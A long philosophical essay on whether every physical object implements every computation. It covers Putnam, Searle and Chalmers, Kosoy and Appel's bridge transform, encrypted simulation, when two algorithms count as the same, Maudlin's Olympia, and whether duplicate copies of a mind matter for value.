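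## Does every object implement every computation?

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of machine that moves between a fixed number of states. On his account, a rock could run Ben's program as well as a machine built for the purpose. John Searle reached a similar conclusion about a wall. If they were right, the world would run every computation whatever anyone did, and a theory that values only computations would give no reason to choose one action over another.

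### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

An early version of the argument, unlike Putnam's, relied on chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), Ian Hinckfuss suggested that the huge number of microscopic processes in a pail of water might happen to match the steps of a human program for a moment.

Take an automaton with three states and no input, in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to A. Over six steps it goes through A, B, C, A, B, C. Putnam's method makes a rock implement it between 12:00 and 12:06:

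1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from changing things around it keep leaving their mark.
2. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s6. Since no state recurs, the collections don't overlap.
3. Define a as "in s1 or s4", b as "in s2 or s5", and c as "in s3 or s6".
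4. Pair a with A, b with B and c with C. The rock goes through a, b, c, a, b, c, just as the automaton requires.

This construction does not depend on the particular rock or automaton. For example, if B led back to B instead of to C, b would cover everything from s2 to s6. Some critics object that "in s1 or s4" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, set this objection aside because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

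The claim that every object implements every automaton is harder to defend for automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't produce the required output for each input. For these automata, Putnam claimed only that any object with the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that return 0 for any number. One returns 0 immediately, while the other first does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime. On Putnam's view, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second.

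Searle's version is less detailed. He said that his wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is always relative to somebody who interprets the physical object. In a passage that White quotes, Searle wrote of a commercial computer that without such an interpreter "there is no computation, just an electronic circuit".

### If a rock runs every life

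Putnam directed his argument at functionalism. It challenges Chalmers's claim that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, which Shagrir calls the computational sufficiency thesis in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. If every rock has every computational structure, then either rocks have minds or the thesis is false.

If every object implements every computation, a functionalist could perhaps accept that rocks think, but a computationalist about value has a worse problem. Suppose Ann can pull Ben out of a river. If she does, the world runs the rest of his life. If she doesn't, the pebbles on the river bed run it anyway, along with every other life he might have had. Rescuing him therefore doesn't change which computations run, so on this view it adds no value. Putnam's proof covers only a limited period, but this barely helps, because lives are limited too and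 pebbles last long enough to run them.

If every object implemented every computation, then in infra-Bayesian physicalism the set α of manifest facts would shrink to {y} in every physical state. Ann's loss could still depend on y, which includes what her own program returns, but not on whether anything in the physical world responds. Her loss would therefore be the same for a world containing only a pebble as for one that also contained ten billion happy people.

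### Lawful changes and separate parts

Most replies to Putnam reject his standard of implementation, under which a matching sequence of states is nearly enough for an object to implement a computation. Chalmers required the changes of state to be lawful, meaning that if the object were in state a, however it got there, it would have to go into state b.

The rock fails this test in two ways. First, a passing cloud at 12:01 could have put it into a state that belongs to none of the collections. Putnam argued that a determines b, since someone who knew the laws of nature and everything acting on the rock could work out what it would do. But this calculation uses the influences that reach the rock during the next minute, so the rock's state and surroundings in the first minute don't determine the change. Second, Putnam's construction covers only the parts of an automaton that a particular run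 reaches. If the automaton had a fourth state, D, which leads to A, the sequence A, B, C, A, B, C would never include D, and nothing in the construction implies that the rock would go from a D-state to an A-state.

Chalmers then showed that these objections are easy to overcome. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably goes through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is any part that stays in whatever position it is put, such as a mark on the rock's surface. We can then let the clock's successive states stand for A, B, C, A and so on when the dial is at 1, and for D, A, B, C and so on when it is at 2. Every change is lawful, including the change from D to A, which would have happened if the dial had been at 2. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

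Chalmers took this to show only that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. They follow one fixed sequence of states, or a few separate ones, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had treated her differently. Adding inputs allows branching, but the matching can still be done. A machine that records all its inputs is in a different state after every possible series of inputs, so each record can be paired with the state the automaton would have reached. If the machine also has a dial and the right outputs, every lawful connection holds. By this standard, the zero-returning machine tests for primes once it has a dial and a record of its inputs.

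Chalmers's solution was to divide states into parts. The state of a combinatorial state automaton is a list of components, like the cells of a grid or the neurons of a brain, and its rules specify how each component's next value depends on the earlier values of the others. To implement one, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. This must hold for every combination of values that could have occurred, including those that didn't. Hardly anything meets this condition by accident, so Chalmers concluded that Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't have the organization of WordStar.

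Chalmers admitted that the definition isn't perfect. It still allows a false implementation if every region records everything that was in all the regions a moment earlier. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No such object could exist for long in our universe, but he thought a good definition should exclude it anyway. The definition may also exclude too much, since an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves a component's value from one place to another.

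Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argued that Chalmers's account has three shortcomings, one of which is that it doesn't block the triviality arguments. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton does on one particular run. Chalmers would agree, but he would say that going through the same sequence of states isn't enough to implement the automaton.

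Chalmers mentions a challenge from Tim Maudlin to the idea that experience depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a brain. The brain no longer meets some of the conditions on what it would have done, but everything that actually happens in it stays the same, and it's hard to believe that the person's experience changes. If Maudlin is right, the conditions that prevent a rock from implementing every computation have nothing to do with why anyone would value a computation.

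### Functions, labels and the cost of the mapping

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account excludes rocks more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computing system on this account is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and one of the system's own functions is to process something, such as strings of digits, by a rule that doesn't depend on the material the digits are made of. A rock's parts have no functions. The account also implies that a calculator that shows 16 for 7 × 9 has miscalculated, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly calculated some other mathematical function.

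This fits engineering better than it fits value. The gardener's bed of bulbs contains the product of 7 and 9 but has no function of calculating it, so it computes nothing on Piccinini's account, although it instantiates the product under the bridge transform. Products are nothing to worry about, but lives may be. If a storm happened to assemble an exact copy of Ben's brain, it would be odd to disregard its pain because its parts had no functions. (A defender might say that functions depend on what the parts do now, and then the copy would have them.)

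Another way to exclude the rock is to limit the mapping. To pair a rock's states with the states of Ben's brain, someone must first work out what Ben's brain does. The pairing is a table with an entry for every step, and all the computation goes into making the table. Jack Copeland objected on these grounds that Putnam's mappings are made after the fact. A rock can't be used to forecast the weather, as a computer can, because we would need to know the forecast already to make the mapping. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* likewise argues that such examples fail on grounds of computational complexity. A commenter on it replied that the mapping does nothing itself, and that whatever activity it interprets still takes place in the rock.

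The commenter has a point if the question is where an experience happens. But the activity in the rock is the same whether we map it to Ben's life or to a word processor, so that activity can't make the rock run one rather than the other. A computationalist could also accept all the mappings but give long ones very little weight.

Sprevak later surveyed four triviality arguments, by Hinckfuss, Searle, Putnam and Chalmers. In his view, they refute the theory that a matching structure is sufficient for implementation, and more sophisticated theories avoid them only by taking on other drawbacks. He tentatively recommended pluralism, the view that more than one account of implementation is legitimate. According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, most defenders of computational theories of mind have accepted that their theories fail if any mapping counts as implementation, and have looked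 for ways to restrict which mappings count.

In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) accepts that a rock implements every computation but denies that this makes computation trivial. He borrows an example from Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards has a definite weight, but it has no definite number until somebody says whether to count cards or packs. The same pile is fifty-two cards or one pack, and nobody thinks this makes counting pointless. Similarly, a rock implements each automaton only under a particular labelling of the rock's states. Once the context fixes a labelling, what the rock computes is a factual question.

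That may be all science needs, but it doesn't help Ann, because no conversation can settle whether a pebble contains someone in agony the way it can settle whether she is counting cards or packs. If value belongs to the computations an object runs under any labelling, Putnam's problem returns. To avoid it by valuing only the computations run under the right labelling, Ann needs an account of which labelling is right.

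### The rock under the bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel's definition needs no labelling. Chalmers asks what the object would do if its own state were different, but the bridge transform depends on what would happen to the object if the program's output were different. Suppose a program makes a chess engine play itself, and returns 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the result considers a world containing only a rock in the sun. The rock gets warm whatever the program returns, so the triple (1, {0, 1}, warm) passes the replacement condition, as the corresponding triple did for the dark screen, and so nothing about the rock requires the program to be running.

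A mapping invented afterwards doesn't change this. Suppose someone works out that White wins and declares that a warm rock means 1. If Black had won, the rock would have been just as warm and she would have declared that a warm rock means 0, so only her declaration depends on the result.

The 2021 transform can't rule out that the rock runs the program, because (1, {1}, warm) always passes too. This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because its losses are effectively monotone and the worst case is therefore the one in which the rock runs nothing. The conservative transform keeps only {0, 1}, so under it the rock definitely doesn't run the program.

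Putnam's construction groups physical states together and renames the groups, and neither step can make a program run under the transform. Renaming has no effect because the two conditions that define the transform don't depend on what the elements of Φ are called. Grouping gives a coarser description, and by Proposition 2.10 anything possible under the detailed description remains possible under the coarser one. So if the program may be uninstantiated when the agent considers every atom in the rock, it may still be uninstantiated after any grouping.

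The transform also excludes the examples that gave Chalmers trouble, without requiring separate physical regions. A clock and a dial go through the same states whatever a program returns. A list of inputs is the same whatever a test for primes would conclude about them, and even the records that triple at every step contain only earlier records and inputs. But the transform is also more permissive than Chalmers's account, because a single digit on a screen, or a recording of the result, is enough to instantiate a long calculation.

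The one exception is Putnam's own kind of example, a three-state automaton in which A leads to B, B to C and C to A. Anybody can see how this automaton behaves, and whatever an agent is certain of counts as manifest in every world. So for an agent certain of these transitions, the rock does run the automaton, and so does empty space.

### Is instantiation relative to a believer?

Searle could reply that this still relies on an interpreter, because the connection between the screen and the chess program is part of the agent's hypothesis. If the agent had a different hypothesis, in which the rock is warm exactly when White wins, then the rock would count as running the program under the transform.

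Observation can refute a hypothesis, but Searle's interpreter can always find an interpretation that fits whatever the wall does. A long row of pebbles, each dark or light, gives an example. On the ordinary hypothesis, their colours are like tosses of a fair coin. On a strange hypothesis, each pebble is dark exactly when the corresponding program on some list returns 1. If the strange hypothesis takes 40 more bits to describe, an agent that favours simplicity gives it about a trillionth of the weight of the ordinary one. The agent can then run the programs and compare their outputs with the pebbles. In a simplified Bayesian version, each match doubles the relative weight of the strange hypothesis, so 40 matches in a row would give the two equal weight, but a single mismatch refutes the strange one. If the pebbles are ordinary, a mismatch will nearly always turn up within the first few.

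Evidence from the actual world can support or refute a rule that covers many cases, but it can't settle a single case taken alone, because the actual world contains only one computational universe and one physical history. If White wins and the rock is warm, the pair (1, warm) fits both the belief that the rock is warm regardless and the belief that it is warm only if White wins. A calculator is different because one short rule, that the display shows the product, covers millions of multiplications, whereas each connection between a rock and a program needs its own clause.

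So anyone who thinks the calculator objectively multiplies must also think that one joint belief objectively describes the world best. Chalmers needs something similar, since he compares his lawful connections to the law of gravity. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realization as a primitive concept, which philosophers can clarify without defining it in other terms. Kosoy and Appel's theory is closer to this view than it looks, because the transform derives which programs run from a joint belief but doesn't explain what makes that belief correct.

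Kosoy and Appel discussed a different kind of relativity, in which what an object encodes depends on the agent's mathematical knowledge. Suppose Ann and Ben agree completely about the physics of a planet of bare rock, but Ann has proved that White wins the game and Ben has no idea who wins. The planet then encodes the result for Ann but may not for Ben. Their tentative answer is that an agent which learns a fact is itself a physical trace of it, but this doesn't cover worlds without the agent.

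Proposition 2.14 implies that we can get Ann's result from Ben's by discarding every possibility in which her theorem is false and deleting from each remaining α the computational universes in which it is false. If Ann shows Ben the proof, they agree. So what the planet instantiates is relative to a set of theorems, not to a person's point of view or choice of interpretation.

If the objective answer is the one that somebody who knew all the theorems would give, then Putnam's conclusion is true. Every theorem an agent learns makes α smaller, and an agent that knew the output of every program would have α = {y} in every physical state. It would therefore find every computation running in every rock. The transform gives interesting answers only for an agent that is ignorant of some mathematics, and the theory doesn't determine how ignorant the agent should be.

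Kosoy and Appel wanted an AI and its user to agree about what is manifest, so that both would minimize the same loss. An AI much better at mathematics than its user would count more computations as running, even if both had the same loss function and physics.

### A result stored under an unknown key

Some objects fall between the screen and the rock because they contain a result in a form that nobody can read. Suppose a device runs the chess program and tosses a coin. A memory cell then stores the result unchanged if the coin lands heads, or the opposite digit if it lands tails. Suppose also that a hypothesis describes only what is left after the run, and not the run itself.

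The answer depends on whether the description includes the coin. If it includes only the cell and the coin is fair, the cell is equally likely to contain 0 or 1 whoever wins. The total variation distance between the two cases is then 0, so the program may be entirely uninstantiated. This is the earlier mixture of a correct screen and a reversed one. If the coin is biased, the cell still carries some information about who wins.

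| What the hypothesis describes | Highest probability that the program is not running |
|---|---|
| The cell, with a fair coin | 1 |
| The cell, with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten | 0.2 |
| The cell and the coin | 0 |

In the last row, the program counts as running even if the coin is at the bottom of the sea. The cell and the coin together determine who won, and the transform does not limit how far apart they can be.

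In another version of the example, there is no coin, but the agent doesn't know whether the manufacturer wired the cell the right way round. It has two equally weighted hypotheses, one for each wiring. It is as uncertain about the stored digit as it was with the fair coin, but the transform applies to each hypothesis separately, so the program certainly runs. The answer is the opposite of the one for the coin because the uncertainty lies between two hypotheses rather than within one.

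This is less arbitrary than it seems, because a physical state is supposed to leave nothing out. It therefore includes the coin, even if someone has since melted it down. By Proposition 2.12, mixing can lose information about which computations run but can't add any. On a complete description, then, a computation can be instantiated even if the key is unknown, though an agent whose description omits the key can't detect it.

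Putnam's rock is an extreme case of the same thing. If a grain in the rock is randomly in state 0 or 1, one of two rules, "read it as it is" or "reverse it", will always turn its state into the result of the chess game. One could say that the grain stores the result under a key that nobody chose. Since the key doesn't physically exist, the grain carries no information about the game. If someone who knows the result writes the right rule in a notebook, the grain and the notebook together do encode it, but that person had to find out who won before writing the rule.

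### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption, the subject of a 2022 post by Tamsin Leake, lets a computer work on encrypted data without first decrypting it, as it would ordinarily have to. Decrypting the result gives the same output as computing on the original data, according to *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* by the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compares it to a locked box with gloves built into the side. Anyone can use the gloves to rearrange the contents without seeing them, but only the person with the key can open the box.

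Suppose a server simulates a day of Ben's life in this encrypted form, and the key is in a safe. The server seems to meet Chalmers's conditions. An encrypted value for each part of Ben's brain sits in its own region of memory, and the values affect one another as the rules of his brain require, including in combinations that never occur. Chalmers requires only that a suitable mapping exists, so destroying the key would not affect whether the server meets his conditions. A limit on length would allow this mapping, which is short because it consists of the key and the decryption program. But finding the mapping without the key may take longer than the universe will last, so a limit on search time would rule it out.

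Under the bridge transform, the answer depends on what the agent knows about the cipher. In a simplified case, the day consists of a single fact, whether Ben is frightened at noon, and the server ends up with one of two long strings, X or Y. One decrypts to "yes" and the other to "no", but the agent hasn't worked out which. The decryption program's output is a mathematical fact, so it belongs to Γ, not to Φ. If the server contains X, then either Ben is frightened and X decrypts to "yes", or he isn't and X decrypts to "no". The largest set α contains both possibilities. As with the lamp that is lit when two programs agree, the world encodes a relation between the simulation and the decryption, but not the output of either.

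If someone opens the safe and decrypts the string, the simulation counts as instantiated. It also counts as instantiated if the agent works out what the decryption program does with X, even though nothing on the server has changed. This is very hard to believe as an account of when a frightened man exists, because anyone who thinks a simulated Ben can be frightened would expect him to have been frightened while the server was running.

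An agent that cares about Ben can avoid this conclusion if its loss function refers to the encrypted version of his program as well as the plain one. The server certainly instantiates the encrypted version, which takes one encrypted state and returns the next. But there is a different encrypted version for every key and every cipher, and the loss function has to specify which of them count as Ben. If it accepts any rule as a cipher, every sufficiently complicated program is Ben's life under some cipher, and Putnam's argument applies again, to programs instead of rocks.

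## When two runs are the same computation

Encryption is not the only reason it is hard for Ann's loss function to specify which programs count as Ben. Two ordinary programs can give the same answer to every question and reach it in different ways. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, discuss several versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid kept subtracting the smaller number from the larger. Modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder. A further version keeps the distance to the nearest multiple, which may lie above or below. For 10 and 36, the three versions go as follows:

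| Version | Numbers produced on the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 26, 16, 6, 4, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Remainder | 6, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Distance to nearest multiple | 4, 2 | 2 |

Under coarse individuation, two programs are the same computation if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, so this table contains one computation. Fine individuation also requires the same steps or the same internal states, so it gives a count of three. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes the two extremes, which are that no two programs are really the same and that any two are the same if they perform the same operation. Most people are somewhere in between, since they call all three versions Euclid's algorithm but regard quicksort and mergesort, two ways of putting a list in order, as different algorithms.

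### The cost of each standard

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that shows what is wrong with the coarse standard. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies as a sensible person might. Whenever somebody speaks to the machine, it finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. If the speaker could choose among a thousand remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would need at least 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. For an hour it would pass for an intelligent person whatever anyone said to it, yet he thought it had no intelligence. He concluded that intelligence depends on the information processing behind the behaviour, though he didn't claim that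 only one kind of processing could make something intelligent.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is not intelligent but denies that its inner workings show this. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that somebody is whispering to him. The machine's way of talking counts against it, because it only repeats what its programmers told it to say.

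On either diagnosis, a table of Ben's replies isn't Ben. But if value belongs to computations, and giving the same answers is enough to be the same computation, then nothing of value is lost when Ben dies as long as the table survives.

The fine standard errs in the opposite direction, by treating too many runs as different. Suppose a computer simulates Ben's brain in detail, and a technician installs a new compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. The new instructions update two distant neurons in the opposite order. If two runs must take exactly the same steps to be the same computation, the new compiler has replaced Ben with someone else. A slight fever would also replace a living person, since it can make a neuron fire a fraction of a millisecond early.

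### A calculation and a table of results

Γ assigns outputs to programs and does not include their steps. But an agent can list each step as a program of its own, so infra-Bayesian physicalism does not require the coarse standard.

Suppose a clerk works out 23 × 47 by long multiplication. She writes down 23 × 7 = 161 and 23 × 40 = 920, then adds the two products to get 1,081. In another world, a clerk reads 1,081 from a printed table of products. The hypothesis about that world describes only the table, not how anyone compiled it. The agent is sure that both clerks get the right answer, but it hasn't done the multiplication itself. It has narrowed 23 × 7 down to 151, 161 or 171, and 23 × 40 down to 910, 920 or 930.

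The agent knows that the total is the sum of the two partial products. By Proposition 2.15, it can therefore drop the total from its list of programs and calculate it when needed, without losing anything. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 computational universes.

| World | Numbers on paper | Largest set of manifest facts α |
|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 161, 920, 1,081 | {(161, 920)} |
| Printed table | 1,081 | {(151, 930), (161, 920), (171, 910)} |

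Both worlds encode the total, because every pair in either set adds up to 1,081, but only the world with the long multiplication encodes the partial products. A loss function that falls by 5 when the total is manifest assigns both worlds the same loss, while one that falls by 5 only when both partial products are manifest assigns a lower loss to the world with the long multiplication.

Proposition 2.15 also covers the new compiler. If the agent can derive every listed step under each compiler from the steps under the other, it can replace either list with the other without changing what is manifest. This condition holds when the new compiler swaps the order of two independent updates, so Ben survives. But the agent must know that the compiler preserves his program, and *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* points out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same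 function.

A table is harder to exclude when the steps can be inferred from its answers. If the agent already knows that 23 × 40 is 920, a total of 1,081 implies that 23 × 7 is 161, so the printed table instantiates both. An agent could infer far more about Ben from Block's table, because many of the conversations in it would be about what he is thinking. If the agent knew his source code, it could rule out any sequence of brain states that didn't fit all his answers, and few sequences might remain.

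The table also encodes Ben's replies in conversations that nobody will ever have with him. If a loss function depended only on his replies, printing the table would count as putting him through every insult and threat in it, even if nobody ever used it.

The loss function therefore determines how finely the agent distinguishes computations. This is enough for an ideal agent. One agent may want correct totals and another may want long multiplication, and neither is making a mistake. But Ann wants to know whether the table is anybody. The theory lets her state either answer precisely but gives her no reason to choose one, so her problem becomes which loss function to choose. This is still useful, because two people with different standards can agree completely about what the world computes and trace their disagreement to their values.

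### Why no standard suits every purpose

Blass and colleagues argued that computer science can't supply the right standard, though Ann might hope it could. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm.

They pointed out that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Most mathematicians would give the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's method the same name, even though the subtraction version is slower and a child who can't yet divide can use it. The answer also depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. A programmer may treat two programs as different because one uses much more memory, which matters on a phone but perhaps not on a larger computer. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers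 to polynomials cares mainly about the idea behind it.

Even one person with one purpose may have no consistent standard for what counts as the same computation. One example is a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no facts. A stepwise program checks the fact at the top, and the answer determines which fact it checks next. After six checks it reaches one of 64 results. A table program checks all 63 facts and then finds the matching row in a table of 2⁶³ (about nine billion billion) rows.

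A series of programs connects the two. Each checks the first k facts, looks up the outcome in a table of 2ᵏ rows, and continues step by step from there. When k is 1, this is the stepwise program, and when k is 63, it is the table program. Raising k by one looks like a minor change, so a reasonable person might call any two neighbours the same algorithm and still deny that the two ends are the same. An equivalence relation doesn't allow this, because if each program is the same as the next, the first must be the same as the last.

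If a similar series led from Ben's program to a table of his replies, any sharp line between a person and a table would separate two nearly identical programs. A loss function assigns numbers, so it doesn't need a sharp line. Its value could rise a little at each stage, provided that the stages leave different outputs in the world.

Other work also does not rely on a single relation. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) assumes only that there is a family of relations, each of which captures the idea of sameness to some degree. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, instead defines a distance between programs, using rewriting rules that never change what a program computes. A chain of rules that turns one program into another is scored by its most complicated rule, where a rule's complexity is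 the length of its shortest description. The distance between the two programs is the lowest score of any such chain.

This distance would not help Ann. Only the most complicated rule in a chain counts, so many small changes never add up to a large distance. A short rule, "check one more fact in advance", turns each program in the decision-tree series into the next, so the distance between the stepwise program and the table program is small. The distance measures how hard it is to describe the change from one program to another, not how differently they run. Doubrovinski also proves that, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate the distance even roughly.

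### Outputs without a process

A loss function can list as many steps as Ann likes, but it can refer only to outputs that the world encodes, so it can't require that a process took place. Like the gardener's bed of bulbs, Ogren's 7-by-9 grid of 63 items instantiates 7 × 9 although nothing in it multiplies.

Specifying the steps of a computation doesn't exclude the grid. Someone who multiplies 9 by 7 through repeated addition gets 9, 18, 27, 36, 45, 54 and 63. These are also the numbers of items in the first row, the first two rows, and so on, so the grid encodes every step even though nobody is adding.

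Similarly, suppose a device records the state of each of Ben's neurons at every millisecond of an afternoon. On Chalmers's account of implementation, the recording doesn't run Ben's program, because changing one stored state wouldn't change the next. Under the bridge transform, the recording encodes every output, because the device would have stored different states if Ben's program had returned different outputs.

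This is less damaging than it sounds. The afternoon already instantiated the program, so the recording adds nothing to α. If Ben never lived through such an afternoon, somebody would have had to work out his brain states to store them, and that would normally involve running his program. A complete record of a brain is therefore good evidence that the brain's program ran somewhere.

If the device instead stored random noise that happened to match the states of Ben's brain exactly, it would not instantiate his program, just as the warm rock did not run the chess program. So two devices with identical contents can differ in what they encode, depending on how the contents got there.

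### Maudlin's machine

Many people think that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on what is physically happening at that time. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued against computational theories of consciousness on the grounds that this principle conflicts with the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness, if consciousness also requires a nontrivial computation.

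Maudlin imagined a computer made of water troughs, pipes and a hose, in which the troughs store the data. Suppose a particular run of a program on this computer would produce an experience. His argument then takes four steps:

1. Work out in advance which troughs the run uses and in what order. Arrange troughs in a row so that a simple machine, called Olympia, only has to move along the row once to reproduce the changes.
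2. Olympia would go wrong if any trough started in a different state, so it doesn't run the program, and on the computational theory it isn't conscious.
3. Attach spare machinery that would take over and continue correctly if a trough were not in the expected state. Olympia now responds correctly in every case, so it runs the program and must be conscious.
4. On the run in question, every trough is in the expected state and the spare machinery never moves. Attaching it has changed nothing that happens, but it is supposed to have created an experience.

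Bruno Marchal had independently found a related argument in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein notes that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on the claim that any sufficiently complex object implements every automaton. Defining implementation so that a rock doesn't implement every automaton is therefore not enough to answer it. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replies that Maudlin misunderstood the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible.

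Under the bridge transform, the run is instantiated whether or not the spare machinery is attached. Somebody had to know the original run to arrange the troughs, so the arrangement already encodes the run's states before anyone turns on the water.

Kosoy and Appel's theory avoids the contradiction, but only by dropping the requirement of nontrivial activity. This would be hard to accept in a theory of consciousness, because it would imply that still water in a row of troughs could have an experience. A theory of value can accept it more easily, because α describes what the whole world encodes and doesn't attribute an experience to the troughs. Besides, working out the run in advance had already instantiated it.

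### Several computations in one brain

A single physical process may carry out more than one computation. In an example from Shagrir, an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If "high" means 1 and the other levels mean 0, the gate computes AND, because it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "low" means 0 and the other levels mean 1, it computes OR, because it returns 1 when at least one input is 1. Unlike Putnam's rock, the gate behaves lawfully for every combination of inputs on both readings.

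Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, generalize this. Their theorem states that some systems complex enough to compute carry out several computations in a single physical process, even on stricter accounts of implementation than Putnam's. If a mind is a computation that a brain performs, one brain might have several minds. The same question arises if the brain's surroundings are used to select the right computation, for example because the muscles respond only to high signals, since the surroundings are physical too and can also be grouped in several ways. Hemmo and Shenker conclude that physics can single out a mind only if kinds of mental state are identical with kinds of physical state.

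Kosoy and Appel's agent does not have to pick out one computation. If a brain's activity encodes the outputs of two programs, both are instantiated, and the loss function can count either or both. Suppose Ben's brain also carried out a computation that amounted to a stranger in agony. Under the later version of the theory, Ann could count this as a harm, although nobody could ever meet the stranger. However, Shagrir's gate is a very small circuit, and no one has shown that grouping a brain's states in a second way would yield anything like a mind.

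Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, distinguishes three choices that somebody has to make before a physical system implements a definite algorithm:

- where the system ends and its environment begins
- which of its features are the inputs and outputs
- what the states of those features mean

For example, a blind woman types a maths question into a laptop. A robot reads the question from the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For her, the algorithm includes the robot, but someone who only wanted to see the question on the screen would say the algorithm ends with the laptop. On Percy's view, physics gives no reason to prefer either boundary.

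According to Percy, computational theories of consciousness are attractive partly because of three properties they are supposed to have: the computation affects what a creature does (causal relevance), any suitable material can run it (substrate neutrality), and only a modest share of physical systems are conscious (assignment discrimination). The trilemma is that the arbitrary choices put every theory Percy examined under pressure to weaken at least one of these properties. Letting an observer make the choices doesn't help, because one person could then change whether another is conscious. Percy does not consider the matter settled in principle, and allows that some more complex algorithm might avoid the trilemma.

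The bridge transform doesn't require any of the three choices, because α describes the whole world. It gives up one of the three promises, causal relevance, because the table in the locked drawer instantiates Ben's replies without affecting anything.

Ann still faces Percy's choices when she writes her loss function. She has to decide whether Ben's program includes his spinal cord, or the diary he uses to remember appointments, and which signals count as inputs. If there is a fact about who is conscious, she might choose a boundary that leaves out someone who suffers.

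## Whether the number of copies matters

Suppose Ann has decided which programs count as Ben. If two computers run the same program from the same starting state with the same inputs, she may think the world contains twice as much of what she values. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, her loss function cannot express this.

The manifest facts α form a set, so each fact can appear only once. If a program returns 0, α is {0} whether one screen shows the result or a thousand do. The physical state includes the number of screens, but losses don't depend on it. Proposition 2.11 applies here too, because an agent that knows what one screen shows can fill in the other 999 without evaluating a program. It makes no difference whether those screens copy the first or belong to computers that did the calculation independently, since the joint belief specifies only which digits occur together, not what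 caused them.

Ann might try to make the number of Bens matter by valuing a larger program that takes the states of two Bens and returns their next states. But if the two Bens never interact, this program just returns Ben's next state twice. An agent that knows this can derive the larger program's output from the smaller one's, so a world with one Ben already instantiates the program for two. The agent that wanted gliders had the same problem. If the two Bens talk to each other, the larger program is a new computation, but the two no longer live the same life as a solitary Ben, because each has a conversation that he doesn't have.

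### Servers, bytes and wires

Kosoy told Filan that whether the universe runs one copy of an agent on a given input or 80 is "not even a well-defined thing". The argument for this has three stages:

1. Two servers in different rooms run the same AI, and we call them two copies.
2. Somebody moves the servers into one room, next to each other.
3. A single computer replaces them. To guard against random errors from cosmic rays, it computes every byte twice.

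The computer in the last stage does everything twice, as the two servers did, but it seems odd to say that it runs two copies. It is also hard to say when the second copy disappeared. Kosoy made a similar point that giving a computer thicker wires means more metal carries each signal, but hardly seems to create more copies of the program. Kosoy concluded that an agent either exists or doesn't, perhaps with some probability. There can still be two copies in the sense that the universe runs the agent on two different inputs, such as a red room and a green room.

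Kosoy's argument shows that anyone who wants to count copies needs a rule for the cases in the middle. It does not show that the cases at the two ends are the same, because things can differ even when the boundary between them is unclear. For example, heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say which grain turns a pile into a heap.

### Bostrom's case for counting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a rule in *Quantity of experience* (2006). He first asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He called the two-experience view Duplication and the one-experience view Unification.

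Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection to making it based on how anyone feels. He thought it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. Unification also implies that your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred in a distant galaxy.

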